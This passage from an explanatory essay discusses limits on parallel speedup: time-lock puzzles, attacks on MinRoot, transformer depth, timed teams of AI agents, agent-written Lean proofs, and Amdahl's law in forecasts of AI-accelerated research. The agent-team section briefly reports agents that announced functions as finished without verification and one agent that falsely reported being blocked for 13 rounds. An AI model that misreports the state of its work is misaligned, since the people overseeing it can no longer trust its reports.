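The small model can also draft several alternatives for each position, so that the large model is more likely to accept one. But the number of drafted words grows quickly with the length of the draft. If the large model is equally likely to choose either of two words at every position, covering every possible three-word continuation takes 14 drafted words (2 + 4 + 8). Covering every four-word continuation takes 30, and every ten-word continuation takes 2,046.

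Pankratov and Alistarh (2025), in *Speculative Decoding Speed-of-Light*, prove a general limit of this kind. If the large model can check P tokens at once, the expected number of tokens per check is at most

(μ + μ₂)/μ² × log P + a constant

Here μ (unrelated to the μ for Newton's method) is the average entropy of the next token, a measure of how unpredictable it is, and μ₂ is a related average that uses squared logarithms. The limit applies even if drafting takes no time and uses exact knowledge of the large model's probabilities. The proof assumes that the text is equally unpredictable everywhere on average, which is not true of real text.

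It also assumes that the random choice of each token is unknown when drafting starts. Zeng and Zanette's method avoids this by drawing the random numbers first and using them both to choose the drafts and to generate the final text. With the numbers fixed, the next token depends only on the large model's probabilities, which the small model has to estimate. In tests of 18 combinations of models and software, each serving one request at a time, the method generated text 4% to 25% faster than existing drafting methods and 1.17 to 3.85 times as fast as ordinary generation.

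## Problems that have stayed serial

The parallel algorithms for carries, matching and recurrent networks are well known because they worked. People seldom publish failed attempts to parallelise a computation, so a collection of successes makes serial problems look rarer than they are. A fairer test would use problems for which people wanted a parallel method but did not find one. Cryptography has some, because a few of its designs are secure only if no such method exists.

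### Time-lock puzzles

Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it before a certain time had passed. The message might be a sealed auction bid or a diary to be kept private for fifty years. A key short enough to find by trying every possibility would delay the reader, but N computers would find it N times as fast, so the length of the delay would depend on the reader's budget. Rivest and colleagues therefore looked for a computation that extra computers would not speed up, and chose repeated squaring.

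The puzzle's creator picks two secret primes, p and q, and publishes their product n. The solver starts with a given number, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by n, and repeats this t times. The final remainder unlocks the message. With p = 11 and q = 23, n is 253. Starting from 2, ten squarings give

4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202, 71

The third number is 3 because 16² = 256, which is 3 more than 253.

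The creator can take a shortcut by reducing the exponent. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. When only the remainder matters, subtracting multiples of (p − 1)(q − 1) = 220 from the exponent does not change the result. Since 1,024 is 144 more than a multiple of 220, the creator can compute 2¹⁴⁴ instead, which also leaves a remainder of 71. This saves little for ten squarings, but the reduced exponent is always below 220, so the creator needs fewer than a hundred operations even if the solver has to do a trillion squarings.

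A solver who knew 220 could do the same, but computing it from n is as hard as finding p and q. That is easy for 253 but far beyond anyone's ability when n is the product of two primes with hundreds of digits.

Combining steps, as a scan does, doesn't speed up repeated squaring. The formula for a block of steps stays short, since two squarings make a fourth power and four make a sixteenth power. But raising a number to the power 2ᵏ still takes k squarings for anyone who can't reduce the exponent.

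### The puzzle of 1999

In April 1999 Rivest set a puzzle of about 80 trillion squarings to keep a time capsule at MIT closed for 35 years. He explains in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* that he estimated a computer of the time could do 3,000 squarings a second in Java. At that speed the puzzle would take more than 800 years. But he assumed that the solver would buy a faster computer every year, and that speeds would rise by 22% a year until 2012 and 7.5% a year after that.

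Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved the LCS35 time-lock puzzle in April 2019, 15 years early. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* reports that he used an ordinary Intel processor and a free arithmetic library. A second team finished the following month using an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure. *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019) reports that Fabrot's computation took three years and three months, while the team's took two months.

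Fabrot's computer did about 780,000 squarings a second. Rivest's forecast implies only about 60,000 for a computer of those years. Part of the gap probably arises because Rivest started from the speed of Java, which was slow at this type of arithmetic in 1999. The FPGA did about 15 million squarings a second.

Neither solver shortened the chain of squarings. Rivest told MIT CSAIL that the challenge of doing the 80 trillion squarings "remains unbroken", but that the resources needed for each squaring had fallen much further than he had predicted. Fabrot succeeded because serial computing had become faster. The other team was about 20 times faster still, at least partly because it used parallelism inside each squaring. A circuit can multiply all the pairs of digits at the same time and add the products in a tree. Rivest and colleagues had mentioned in 1996 that a little parallelism of this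 kind might be possible. The team used a squaring method by Erdinç Öztürk, who notes in *Modular Multiplication Algorithm Suitable For Low-Latency Circuit Implementations* (2019) that designers had previously cared more about throughput than about the latency of a single multiplication.

Nobody knows how much faster modular squaring could get. Wesolowski and Williams (2020) proved in *Lower bounds for the depth of modular squaring* that a circuit that does this for any 2,048-bit number must have a path of at least 12 gates. That is only one more than the obvious minimum, since an output that depends on 2,048 bits needs a path of at least 11 two-input gates. At 10 picoseconds per gate, 12 gates would take 0.12 nanoseconds, whereas the FPGA took about 66 nanoseconds. The true minimum is probably much higher than 12 gates.

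Proofs about longer computations are no stronger. Bathie and Williams report in *Towards Stronger Depth Lower Bounds* that the best lower bound on circuit depth for any explicit problem in NP is about 3 log₂ n, which is 33 gates for an input of 2,048 bits. NP is the class of problems whose answers are easy to check with a suitable hint, and it includes Rivest's puzzle because anyone given p and q can check the answer quickly. So no one has proved that a circuit a few dozen gates deep couldn't compute the result of all 80 trillion squarings.

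In 2019, Rivest replaced the puzzle with one that requires 2⁵⁶ squarings, about 900 times as many. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019) estimates that it will remain unsolved for at least 15 years. At the FPGA's speed, solving it would take about 150 years.

### MinRoot

A verifiable delay function is a time-lock computation whose result comes with a proof that others can check quickly. The developers of the Ethereum blockchain wanted one for generating random numbers. Thirty-two participants each contribute a value, and the last can try several and submit the one with the most favourable outcome. If computing the outcome takes long enough, the last participant has to submit a value before knowing the outcome.

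The developers first planned to use repeated squaring, which requires creating n without anyone learning p and q. Herold, Kadianakis and colleagues recount in *Statement regarding the public report on the analysis of MinRoot* that auditors found an attack on the planned procedure. The developers then turned to MinRoot, a 2021 design that uses a single public prime and has no secret to protect.

Each round of MinRoot computes a fifth root and does a few additions, and a typical run has about a trillion rounds. With a 256-bit prime, the usual way to find a fifth root takes about 254 successive squarings, while checking it takes three multiplications. The designers claimed that no attacker could run MinRoot more than twice as fast as an honest user, even with 2¹²⁸ processors.

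The prime 23 gives a small example of the method. Modulo 23, the fifth root of a number is its ninth power, because 5 × 9 = 45 is 1 more than a multiple of 22. The fifth root of 2 is therefore 6, the remainder when 2⁹ = 512 is divided by 23. As a check, 6⁵ = 7,776 leaves a remainder of 2. Similarly, the fifth root of 3 is 18.

The shortcut works because the root of a product is the product of the roots. Suppose a table lists 6 and 18 as the fifth roots of 2 and 3, working with remainders on division by 23. The root of 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 is then 6 × 6 × 18 = 648, which leaves 4. The number 13 is not a product of 2s and 3s, but multiplying it by 2⁵ gives 416, which leaves 2. The root of 2 is 6, and dividing that by 2, the root of 2⁵, gives 3 as the root of 13. This is correct, since 3⁵ = 243 leaves 13.

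*Cryptanalysis of Algebraic Verifiable Delay Functions* (Biryukov, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) applies this to 256-bit numbers. In one version, 17 million groups of processors each multiply the number by a different fifth power. Each group's 1.5 billion processors then test the result for divisibility by the primes below 34 billion, one prime per processor. Only about one number in three million is a product of these primes alone, but with 17 million attempts, a few groups should succeed. A successful group multiplies the stored roots of its primes together in pairs. The whole calculation takes about as long as six multiplications.

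Other versions use fewer processors but need a table of about a trillion stored numbers. The times below are in multiplications.

| Processors | Time for one root | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (usual method) | 256 | 1 |
| 34 million | 68 | 3.7 |
| 540 million | 13 | 20 |
| 25 quadrillion | 6 | 42 |

All three parallel versions exceed the designers' limit of two, though they use processors very inefficiently. The figures also leave out communication, which is a serious problem because the processors must exchange results after every root. The best existing chip takes 230 nanoseconds per root, and light travels only 70 metres in that time. Biryukov and colleagues do not know whether anyone could build such a machine. VeeDo, a similar design from 2020, uses a 128-bit prime, for which about 8,000 processors and a trillion stored numbers would be enough, and that may be practical.

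The attack on MinRoot shortens each round, but the rounds must still run one after another. The FPGA's parallel squaring likewise sped up each step without reducing the number of steps. MinRoot left more room for speedup because each round was a chain of 254 squarings, which its designers wrongly believed was the fastest way to compute it.

A group of specialists found the attack at a three-day workshop in 2023, but Leonard Adleman and Kireeti Kompella had published a similar method in 1988. That was thirty years before Sloth++, the oldest of the three designs that the attack affected. Engineers had already developed a chip for MinRoot when Ethereum put its plans on hold.

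### Cellular automata and physical simulation

Some problems may be serial even though no one designed them to be. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu and colleagues argue that this is true of four kinds of problem: predicting cellular automata, simulating many interacting bodies, making sequences of decisions, and answering mathematical questions. They conclude that progress in machine learning will require longer chains of computation as well as more processors.

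A simple example is Rule 110, a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. The cell becomes 0 if the three values, from left to right, are 000, 100 or 111, and 1 otherwise.

A problem isn't necessarily serial just because the obvious method computes one row after another. Under Rule 90, for instance, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1. The same rule gives the cell's value after two steps from the cells two places away, after four steps from the cells four places away, and so on for each power of two. A program can therefore cover 1,000 steps in six jumps of 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8 steps.

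Nobody knows of any such jumps for Rule 110, and there is good reason to doubt that they exist. With a suitable starting row, Rule 110 can imitate any computer, so a general way to skip its steps would also skip the steps of other programs. Tables like Dymond and Tompa's do allow short jumps, so Liu and colleagues overstate the case when they say that a program has to simulate every step, "without shortcuts". A cell's value ten steps later depends on only 21 cells, so a table for ten-step jumps needs about two million entries, but one for twenty-step jumps would need about two trillion.

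Liu and colleagues base their argument about moving bodies on the billiard-ball computer that Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli described in 1982. A ball on a path stands for 1, an empty path stands for 0, and collisions act as logic gates. A program that could predict every arrangement of balls could therefore evaluate any circuit. But planets and gases are not arranged as computers, and simulating them may be much easier to parallelise. For example, simulating the particle moving between two valleys took far fewer rounds of Newton's method than there were time steps. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that typical cases may be easier than the hardest ones and that an approximate answer may be enough.

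#### From theorems to practical tasks

The argument is weakest for mathematical questions. In a school problem about prices and quantities, each quantity depends on earlier ones, as in an arithmetic circuit, and evaluating arithmetic circuits is P-complete. But a school problem may have only a few steps, and parallel processors can evaluate shallow circuits quickly.

Liu and colleagues also cite experiments in which a language model did better on mathematics when it wrote one long solution than when it wrote several short ones and took the most common answer, with the same total number of tokens. This is good evidence that longer reasoning helps. But voting does not divide a problem among processors, because every attempt starts from the beginning. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about parallel methods that split up the steps of one solution.

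The claims in the paper have different kinds of support.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Some problems in P have no NC algorithm | Unproved, but widely believed |
| Predicting cellular automata and colliding bodies in general is inherently serial | Follows if P and NC differ |
| Some specially constructed decision problems are inherently serial, even for nearly optimal decisions | Liu and colleagues' theorem, if P and NC differ |
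| Typical simulations and mathematical questions are inherently serial | Conjecture, with some experimental evidence for the value of longer reasoning |

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

In exchange for parallel training, a transformer with 96 layers performs only 96 layers of computation in a pass, however long the text. According to Liu and colleagues, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer can compute only functions in the class TC⁰ in one pass. Circuits in TC⁰ have a fixed depth regardless of input length, and their number of gates is polynomial in that length. A gate can take any number of inputs, and some gates output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

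The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, a layer width that grows at most polynomially with the input length, and limited numerical precision. Similar results hold for state space models such as Mamba.

Suppose a model reads a list of instructions for rearranging five cups and must say where each cup ends up. Combining rearrangements is associative, so a scan can process 1,024 instructions in ten rounds. The number of rounds grows with the length of the list, and most theorists doubt that any circuit of fixed depth with a polynomial number of gates can do the task. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can do it in one pass for lists of every length. But a 32-layer model might have enough layers for ten rounds, so it could still handle 1,024 instructions.

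Liu and colleagues write that transformers are "provably incapable" of solving general cases of their four kinds of problem. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem limits transformers to TC⁰, but the claim also depends on the assumption that the problems lie outside TC⁰.

#### Writing out the steps

A model can get around the limit by writing down intermediate results, a practice called chain of thought. In the cup problem, it can write the current arrangement after each instruction and read it back before the next, so each pass handles only one rearrangement. Liu and colleagues cite several papers showing that transformers can solve every problem in P if they write a polynomial number of tokens. These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them.

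Serial steps take time again when a model writes text. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model with 96 layers takes 96 layer steps to read a text of 32,768 tokens, but 96 × 32,768, or about 3.1 million, to write it.

A method can also run many steps in sequence without gaining much serial power. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, start from random noise and refine it over hundreds of passes. Liu and colleagues prove that if a single pass stays within TC⁰, a well-trained diffusion model can't solve problems outside TC⁰, even with unlimited passes. This is because the error from using only T passes is roughly proportional to d/T, where d measures how many independent ways the output can vary. If d stays the same as the input grows, a fixed number of passes is nearly as good as an unlimited number. The theorem does not apply if d grows with the input, as it might for long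 texts.

### How much an unsuccessful search proves

For both repeated squaring and Rule 110, nobody knows how to summarise a long block of steps without doing about as much serial work as the block itself. In repeated squaring, a solver also can't guess all the intermediate squares and gradually correct them, because a single wrong digit in one makes the later ones useless. Nor can the solver accept a different answer, as the organiser of the committee meetings could, because only one number unlocks the message.

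The failure to find an NC algorithm for a problem is strongest as evidence that none exists when the problem is P-complete. An NC algorithm for any P-complete problem would give one for all the others, so each failed search is evidence about all of them. Researchers in several fields have studied these problems for decades, often for reasons unrelated to parallel computing.

Repeated squaring is not known to be P-complete, so even a proof that P and NC differ would not show that it is serial. Confidence that it is serial rests mainly on the long history of attempts to factor large numbers. There is also a proof that skipping squarings is as hard as factoring for algorithms that use only general rules of arithmetic. Those algorithms cannot inspect the numbers themselves, so the proof does not cover methods like the attack on MinRoot, which split numbers into small primes.

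The lack of a known shortcut for MinRoot was weak evidence that none existed, because hardly anyone had looked for one. Herold and colleagues say that its designers tested it against the standard attacks on hash functions and ciphers, which turned out to be the wrong ones. They add that few researchers had studied what huge numbers of processors could achieve, because using so many for a small gain is wasteful. The same gap in knowledge affects estimates of how fast a single squaring can be.

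Even a long search for a parallel algorithm can succeed, as it did in 2026 for matching workers to jobs without random numbers. The known cases are a poor guide to how often serial steps can be removed, because cryptographers choose problems that look serial, while textbooks on parallel algorithms cover problems with good parallel solutions. Nobody has made a comparable search for mathematical reasoning and most other practical tasks, because these tasks haven't been defined precisely enough to say what a parallel algorithm would have to compute.

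## Measured speedups from teams of AI agents

Researchers can time several AI agents working on a practical task such as writing software, even though nobody can state the task's span. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in many steps, running commands and editing files. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) timed teams of agents and compared their speedups with Amdahl's formula.

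Each job consisted of 20 subtasks, each of which was to write one short Python function. Together the functions made up a mathematics library, an analysis of sales data or a program for drawing images. Some of the functions formed a chain, in which an agent could not claim a function until the one before it was finished. The researchers varied the length of the chain.

| Version | Functions in the chain | Independent functions | Amdahl's limit, 5 agents | Limit with overlap, 5 agents |
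|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 2 | 18 | 3.6 | 5 |
| Mixed | 10 | 10 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Highly serial | 16 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Both limits treat all functions as equally long. Amdahl's formula also assumes that the serial and parallel parts do not overlap, so it is not quite the right limit here. In the mixed version, one agent could write the chain while another wrote the ten independent functions, for a speedup of 2. For two agents, the formula gives a speedup of only 1.33, which is what they would get if the agent writing the chain also had to write half of the independent functions, for a total of 15, while its teammate wrote the other five.

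Each team had one to five agents, all running the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2). In the first experiment, a program assigned the functions in advance and gave the whole chain to one agent. The highly parallel jobs had a median speedup of 2.19, the mixed jobs gained less, and the highly serial jobs gained almost nothing. For teams of two to five agents, Amdahl's limits on the highly parallel jobs are 1.8, 2.5, 3.1 and 3.6, and the measured speedups were significantly lower. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of the shortfall. Teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 were not significantly below the limits.

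Part of the loss came from waiting. In one mixed job, the agent with the chain also had independent functions to write, while a teammate that had finished its own functions kept offering to help. Nearly half of the replies in that run achieved nothing, including one in which an agent promised to "stand by and cheer them on". Agents also worked in rounds, and each round lasted until the slowest agent finished. The slowest agent typically took 1.7 seconds longer than the average on highly parallel jobs and 3.9 seconds longer on mixed ones.

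### Agents that choose their own work

In a second experiment, the agents had to divide up the functions themselves. The median speedup over all jobs fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so a typical team took about 14% longer than a single agent.

In one run, three agents claimed the same number-formatting function in the first round. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three. Agents also overwrote each other's files and tried to write functions before the ones they depended on existed. When agents chose their own work, the median number of failed tests was 19, compared with four when a program assigned it.

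Coordination took time even without such conflicts. If all five agents talk to each other, they have ten lines of communication, whereas a leader with four helpers has only four. Teams that chose their own work sent more messages and had more rounds in which agents communicated but finished nothing. One agent reported that it was blocked in 13 rounds in a row, although the code for the next 11 functions was already written. However, letting agents choose their own work cut the typical wait for the slowest agent from 2.6 seconds to 1.4, because faster agents could take over unfinished work.

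On highly serial jobs with assigned work, teams used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent for a speedup of 1.13. When agents chose their own work, larger teams used more tokens but were no faster.

The figure of 0.88 may be too favourable. Mieczkowski and colleagues repeated runs that hit the round limit, and excluded those that still failed after two more attempts. Such failures occurred only when agents chose their own work. The agents also reported when a function was finished, and the system did not check that it passed its tests.

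However, one short function is very little work. Fixed coordination overhead matters less when each worker's share takes longer, as with the loops in the Overhead Law. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about jobs that take an agent hours or days.

### Success rates instead of times

Other studies of agent teams mostly measure how often the teams succeed, not how quickly. Lin (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, tested six multi-agent systems against a single agent on ten sets of reasoning, coding and tool-use tasks. All used GPT-4.1, with the same tools and scoring rules. Only one of the six scored higher than the single agent, and its lead was small enough to be due to chance. The other five were 2.6 to 11.3 percentage points less accurate.

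In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) had more success with agents that shared their findings in a common folder. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, a team matched four times as many agents working separately. With 33 agents, teams solved 8.0% of the tasks, compared with 4.6% for separate agents. In another test, a team of four compressed an image classifier to 1,957 bytes, while the best separate agent got it down to 3,160.

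Agents that work separately can't use each other's discoveries, so they may all make the same mistakes. But Park and colleagues found that when computing power is limited or there is no clear measure of progress, separate agents may do better than agents that communicate.

These results can't be converted into speedups. A speedup compares the times needed to reach the same result, but teams reliably solved some puzzles that no single agent solved.

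### Two very large proofs

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in a 129-page paper in 1995. Dozens of agents took 11 days to turn a simplified version of his argument into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines.

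The agents failed at first because they lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded after moving to a platform described in *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The platform stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof, and a proof may use statements that nobody has proved yet. An agent can therefore prove a hard theorem from, say, three simpler statements, and three other agents can work on those. When all three have proofs, the platform marks the original theorem as proved.

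Stating lemmas before proving them removes a wait that the coding agents could not avoid. A proof that uses a lemma depends only on the lemma's statement, so an agent can finish the proof before the lemma itself is proved. Agents therefore don't have to prove a chain of 100 lemmas one at a time, provided someone can write down all the statements in advance. Parareal divides a simulation in a similar way, by guessing the state at the start of each time slice, but it has to correct those guesses in later rounds, whereas a lemma's statement needs no correction if it is true.

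Separate checking also lets an agent work on one lemma without reading or recompiling the rest of the project. When agents edit shared files, a change to one file can force Lean to recompile everything that depends on it. Chen and colleagues report that earlier projects therefore merged changes through a single queue, which became the bottleneck for large groups of agents.

#### What still had to wait

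The timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* shows several remaining delays. Someone has to write a statement before others can work on it, and work built on a false statement can be wasted. Agents usually checked each other's statements first, but some errors got through. On the ninth day, an agent found a false statement in one branch of the proof, and the team took almost three hours to correct it and finish the branch.

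Some finished parts of the proof also depended on unfinished ones. By the ninth day, the agents had completed all 16 steps of one part of the argument, but these relied on a foundational result that nobody had proved. Two of the deepest parts stayed open until 10 pm on the last evening, when an agent proved the last missing statement. Within seconds, the platform marked both parts and Fermat's Last Theorem as proved.

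The platform had checked each proof only against the statements that proof used, so the complete proof still needed checking. The team recompiled every theorem the next morning and built the complete proof as a single project the day after. A full build takes almost six hours on 96 cores.

Working separately also led the agents to duplicate work. About a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of declarations from elsewhere in the project, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. As with a parallel scan, the total work increased in exchange for less waiting.

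#### The classification of finite simple groups

Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes an even larger project. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry, and the original proof that mathematicians have a complete list of them covers about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. The company's staff directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

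The agents started from a plan of the proof, which the published literature had already divided into theorems. However, the project found a problem in one published argument and had to use a different one. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports 100 milestones and 2.05 million declarations in the finished work.

### Why the proofs give no speedup

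Neither project had a single agent do the same job, so nobody can calculate how much time the extra agents saved. The number of agents doesn't measure the speedup, because some may have been waiting or repeating work. Forecasts can't replace a single-agent run either, because they can be far off. On the morning of the fifth day, the Fermat agents' plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major theorem, and they finished it that evening.

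Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, report that 1,000 agents reproduced the Fermat proof in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the first team. The two runs are not directly comparable, because the later one used a newer model with different tools and started with 47 lemmas from the first proof and a list of 60 statements to prove.

The agents also wrote only a third as many tokens. This made the work about three times faster, and producing tokens faster accounted for another factor of three. But the number of agents had risen much more than threefold, from dozens to 1,000, so each agent must have produced tokens more slowly on average, perhaps partly because of waiting for Lean or for other agents.

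Comparisons between other proof projects are just as unreliable. Chen and colleagues list one textbook that took 30,000 agents seven days and another that took six agents 13 days. The finished proofs were similar in length (130,000 and 151,000 lines), but the books were different and the six agents used newer models. Chen and colleagues warn that their figures do not come from a controlled experiment.

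A proper test would give the same model the same statements and tools and vary only the number of agents. If a single agent took too long, researchers could estimate its time from records of how long the agents in a team waited, as the Sandia team did for its enlarged wave problem. With agents, they would also have to subtract duplicated work. A single agent might also lose track of the project and never finish.

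### Decisions that people have to make

Even if agents can divide their own work well, they may have to wait for people. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models a job as E decisions. A share ν of these are novel, meaning that the agent can't predict what the person wants. The person has to specify the novel decisions, check the output, correct errors and divide the job into pieces. Total human effort is

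H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where the three c's are the average effort per decision for checking, correcting and dividing.

In one of Liang's simulations, 30% of decisions are novel. A job of 1,000 decisions takes about 300 units of effort to specify, 50 to check and 490 to correct, or 840 in total. With a more capable agent, checking falls to 20 units and correction to about 39, but specification still takes 300, so the total is 359. With either agent, doubling the size of the job doubles the effort.

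The model depends on five assumptions.

| Assumption | If it is false |
|---|---|
| Decisions are roughly independent | One general instruction can settle many decisions |
| A fixed share of decisions is novel, and the rest are routine | Partly predictable decisions need less human effort, though Liang expects it to stay proportional to E |
| People must inspect the output | Automatic checks can stop checking effort from growing with the job |
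| People know in advance what they want | In exploratory work, they must also react to results |
| The agent does not learn during the job | Specification effort may grow only as log E |

The simulations assume these things rather than test them, as Liang acknowledges. The Fermat project shows what can happen when the third assumption is false. Lean checked the proof, and people only wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally gave instructions about priorities. People also had few decisions to make about the goal or how to reach it, since the theorem already had a published proof.

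Liang calls the model "structurally identical" to Amdahl's law, with ν in place of the serial fraction f. That is true only if one person makes all the decisions. In the example with the better agent, if each unit of effort takes a minute, one person needs about six hours however many agents there are. H measures total human work, not the longest chain of decisions, so if the decisions really are independent, several people can make them at the same time. In Liang's own model of teams, total effort grows in proportion to E, but the time can grow as slowly as √E.

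### More code than releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar pattern in software development. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Amdahl's reasoning would predict this if AI speeds up coding much more than the other work that goes into a release, such as deciding what to build, reviewing changes and testing.

A serial fraction calculated from these figures would mean little. If coding became 2.8 times as fast, everything else took as long as before, and releases came 1.3 times as fast, the general form of Amdahl's law would imply that coding originally took 36% of the time and everything else 64%. Even instant coding would then make releases at most about 1.6 times as fast.

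But coding activity measures output, not the time coding takes, and 180% is the top of a range. The number of releases measures throughput, and a release can contain more changes than before. Most importantly, work that AI has not sped up need not be serial. If releases are waiting for a single reviewer who can check ten changes a day, a second reviewer could double the number checked each day.

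## Does Amdahl's law cap the speed of AI research?

AI research, like software development, has stages that AI speeds up by very different amounts. Some critics of forecasts of explosive AI progress therefore cite Amdahl's law. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI research consists of many stages, such as choosing questions, writing code, running experiments and collecting data.
2. AI will speed up some of these stages very little.
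3. Faster work in one stage cannot make up for slow work in another.
4. The mix of stages stays the same.

If all four are true, the slow stages cap the overall speedup. If AI doesn't speed up the stages that take 10% of the time today, research can become at most ten times as fast. A 2,000-fold speedup is possible only if those stages take less than 0.05% of the time today, or one hour in a 2,000-hour working year.

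### The AI 2027 forecast

The 2,000-fold figure comes from AI 2027, a 2025 forecast of how AI could take over its own development. Steve Newman, a software engineer, challenged it in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). The forecasters first estimated how long people would need for each advance without AI, and then how much AI would speed up the work. Newman gives their middle estimates.

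| Advance | Time without AI help | Speedup at the start | Speedup at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 years | 5 | 25 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 | 250 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence in all fields | 95 years | 250 | 2,000 |

Even at the lower speedup in each row, these 117 years of work take about 22 months. Limiting every speedup to 10 would raise that to 12 years, but a limit of 100 would add only about seven months, so the forecast of rapid progress does not depend on a speedup of 2,000.

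Newman argued that such large speedups require AI to accelerate nearly every detail of research, including cleaning data, designing tests and managing training runs. He gave the example of 200 activities that each make up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is little better than people at ten of them, those ten still take at least 1% of the original time, and the overall speedup can't exceed 100-fold.

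The forecasters had already answered a version of this objection by denying the third premise. They imagined an AI that chooses experiments extremely well but doesn't carry them out any faster. If carrying them out takes half of the researchers' time, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to a factor of 2. But suppose one in ten of the experiments that people choose is useful, and half of the AI's are. The AI then needs only a fifth as many experiments to get the same number of useful results, so its better judgement reduces the work in the slow stage too, as a better algorithm can.

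Newman accepted that choosing experiments well can make up for some slow stages, but not all. He also expected AI to become good at running experiments before it became good at choosing them.

#### What Newman conceded

In the comments, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that the forecast's milestones already include the bottlenecks. By definition, a superhuman AI researcher can do the whole job of the best human researcher, only faster. Even if it is no better than people at Newman's ten activities and extra copies don't help with them, an AI that works 30 times as fast as a person does them 30 times as fast, which raises the limit from 100 to 3,000. One of the forecasters agreed with his reasons.

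Newman conceded that his use of Amdahl's law rested mainly on "my misunderstanding of the milestones". He had taken "AI researcher" to mean something narrower than every activity that goes into building better models. If the term covers all of those activities, he thought the forecast allowed too little time to get from a superhuman coder to that milestone. Greenblatt thought the forecast's speedups were too high and its estimates of human working time somewhat too long.

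Given the concession, Amdahl's law is still relevant until AI can do every part of the job. The forecast gives a fivefold speedup for an AI that is superhuman at coding. If that AI sped up only coding, coding would have to take up at least 80% of research time today for research to go five times faster. Once AI can do the whole job, Greenblatt argued, an objection has to be about something other than the researchers' abilities, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments.

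### When the mix of work changes

The fourth premise is doubtful because people choose their methods to suit the resources they have. As in Gustafson's scaled speedup, a company with far more AI labour could take on questions it would otherwise have skipped. This would increase total research, but it would bring a particular goal sooner only if some of the new questions led to it.

Work on the same goal can also shift towards the fast stages. Suppose a company can find an improvement in two ways. One takes 2 days of thinking and coding and 8 days of large training runs. The other takes 90 days of thinking and coding but only 1 day of small runs. The company chooses the first because it takes 10 days instead of 91.

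Then AI makes thinking and coding 100 times as fast. The first method still takes just over 8 days, and Amdahl's law correctly limits its speedup to 1.25. But the second method now takes 1.9 days, so the company switches to it and gets the improvement about five times as fast as before. The small runs still take a day, which limits the speedup to 10 instead of 1.25.

A similar change may happen across whole economies. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson cites the economist Chad Jones's hypothesis that businesses at first lack the equipment to make good use of a sudden influx of workers, but later invent methods that suit the new balance of workers and equipment. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks, though nobody has observed this.

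Such a switch requires a method that avoids the slow stage, and there may not be one. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider training runs the most important slow process, since a run can take three months or more. Companies can keep improving one model after its main training, or make training more efficient. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go, and that there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes will hold research back.

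### How easily one input replaces another

The third premise is a matter of degree, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, one input can't replace the other at all, just as 100 left shoes and one right shoe make only one pair. The higher σ is, the more an abundant input can make up for a scarce one.

A standard formula for output Y from two inputs, K and L, is

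Y = (fK^ρ + (1 − f)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Both inputs start at 1, and f is the weight of K. If σ is 1/2, then ρ is −1. Keeping K at 1 and raising L to N gives

Y = 1/(f + (1 − f)/N)

This is Amdahl's formula, with K as the speed of the serial part and L as the speed of the rest. In models of AI research, K is often computing power and L is the labour of human and AI researchers. If K stays at 1 and L grows without end, the highest possible output for any σ below 1 is

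maximum Y = (1/f)^(σ/(1 − σ))

| σ | ρ | Maximum, f = 50% | Maximum, f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | −2 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | −1 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 4 | 100 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 | 100,000 |
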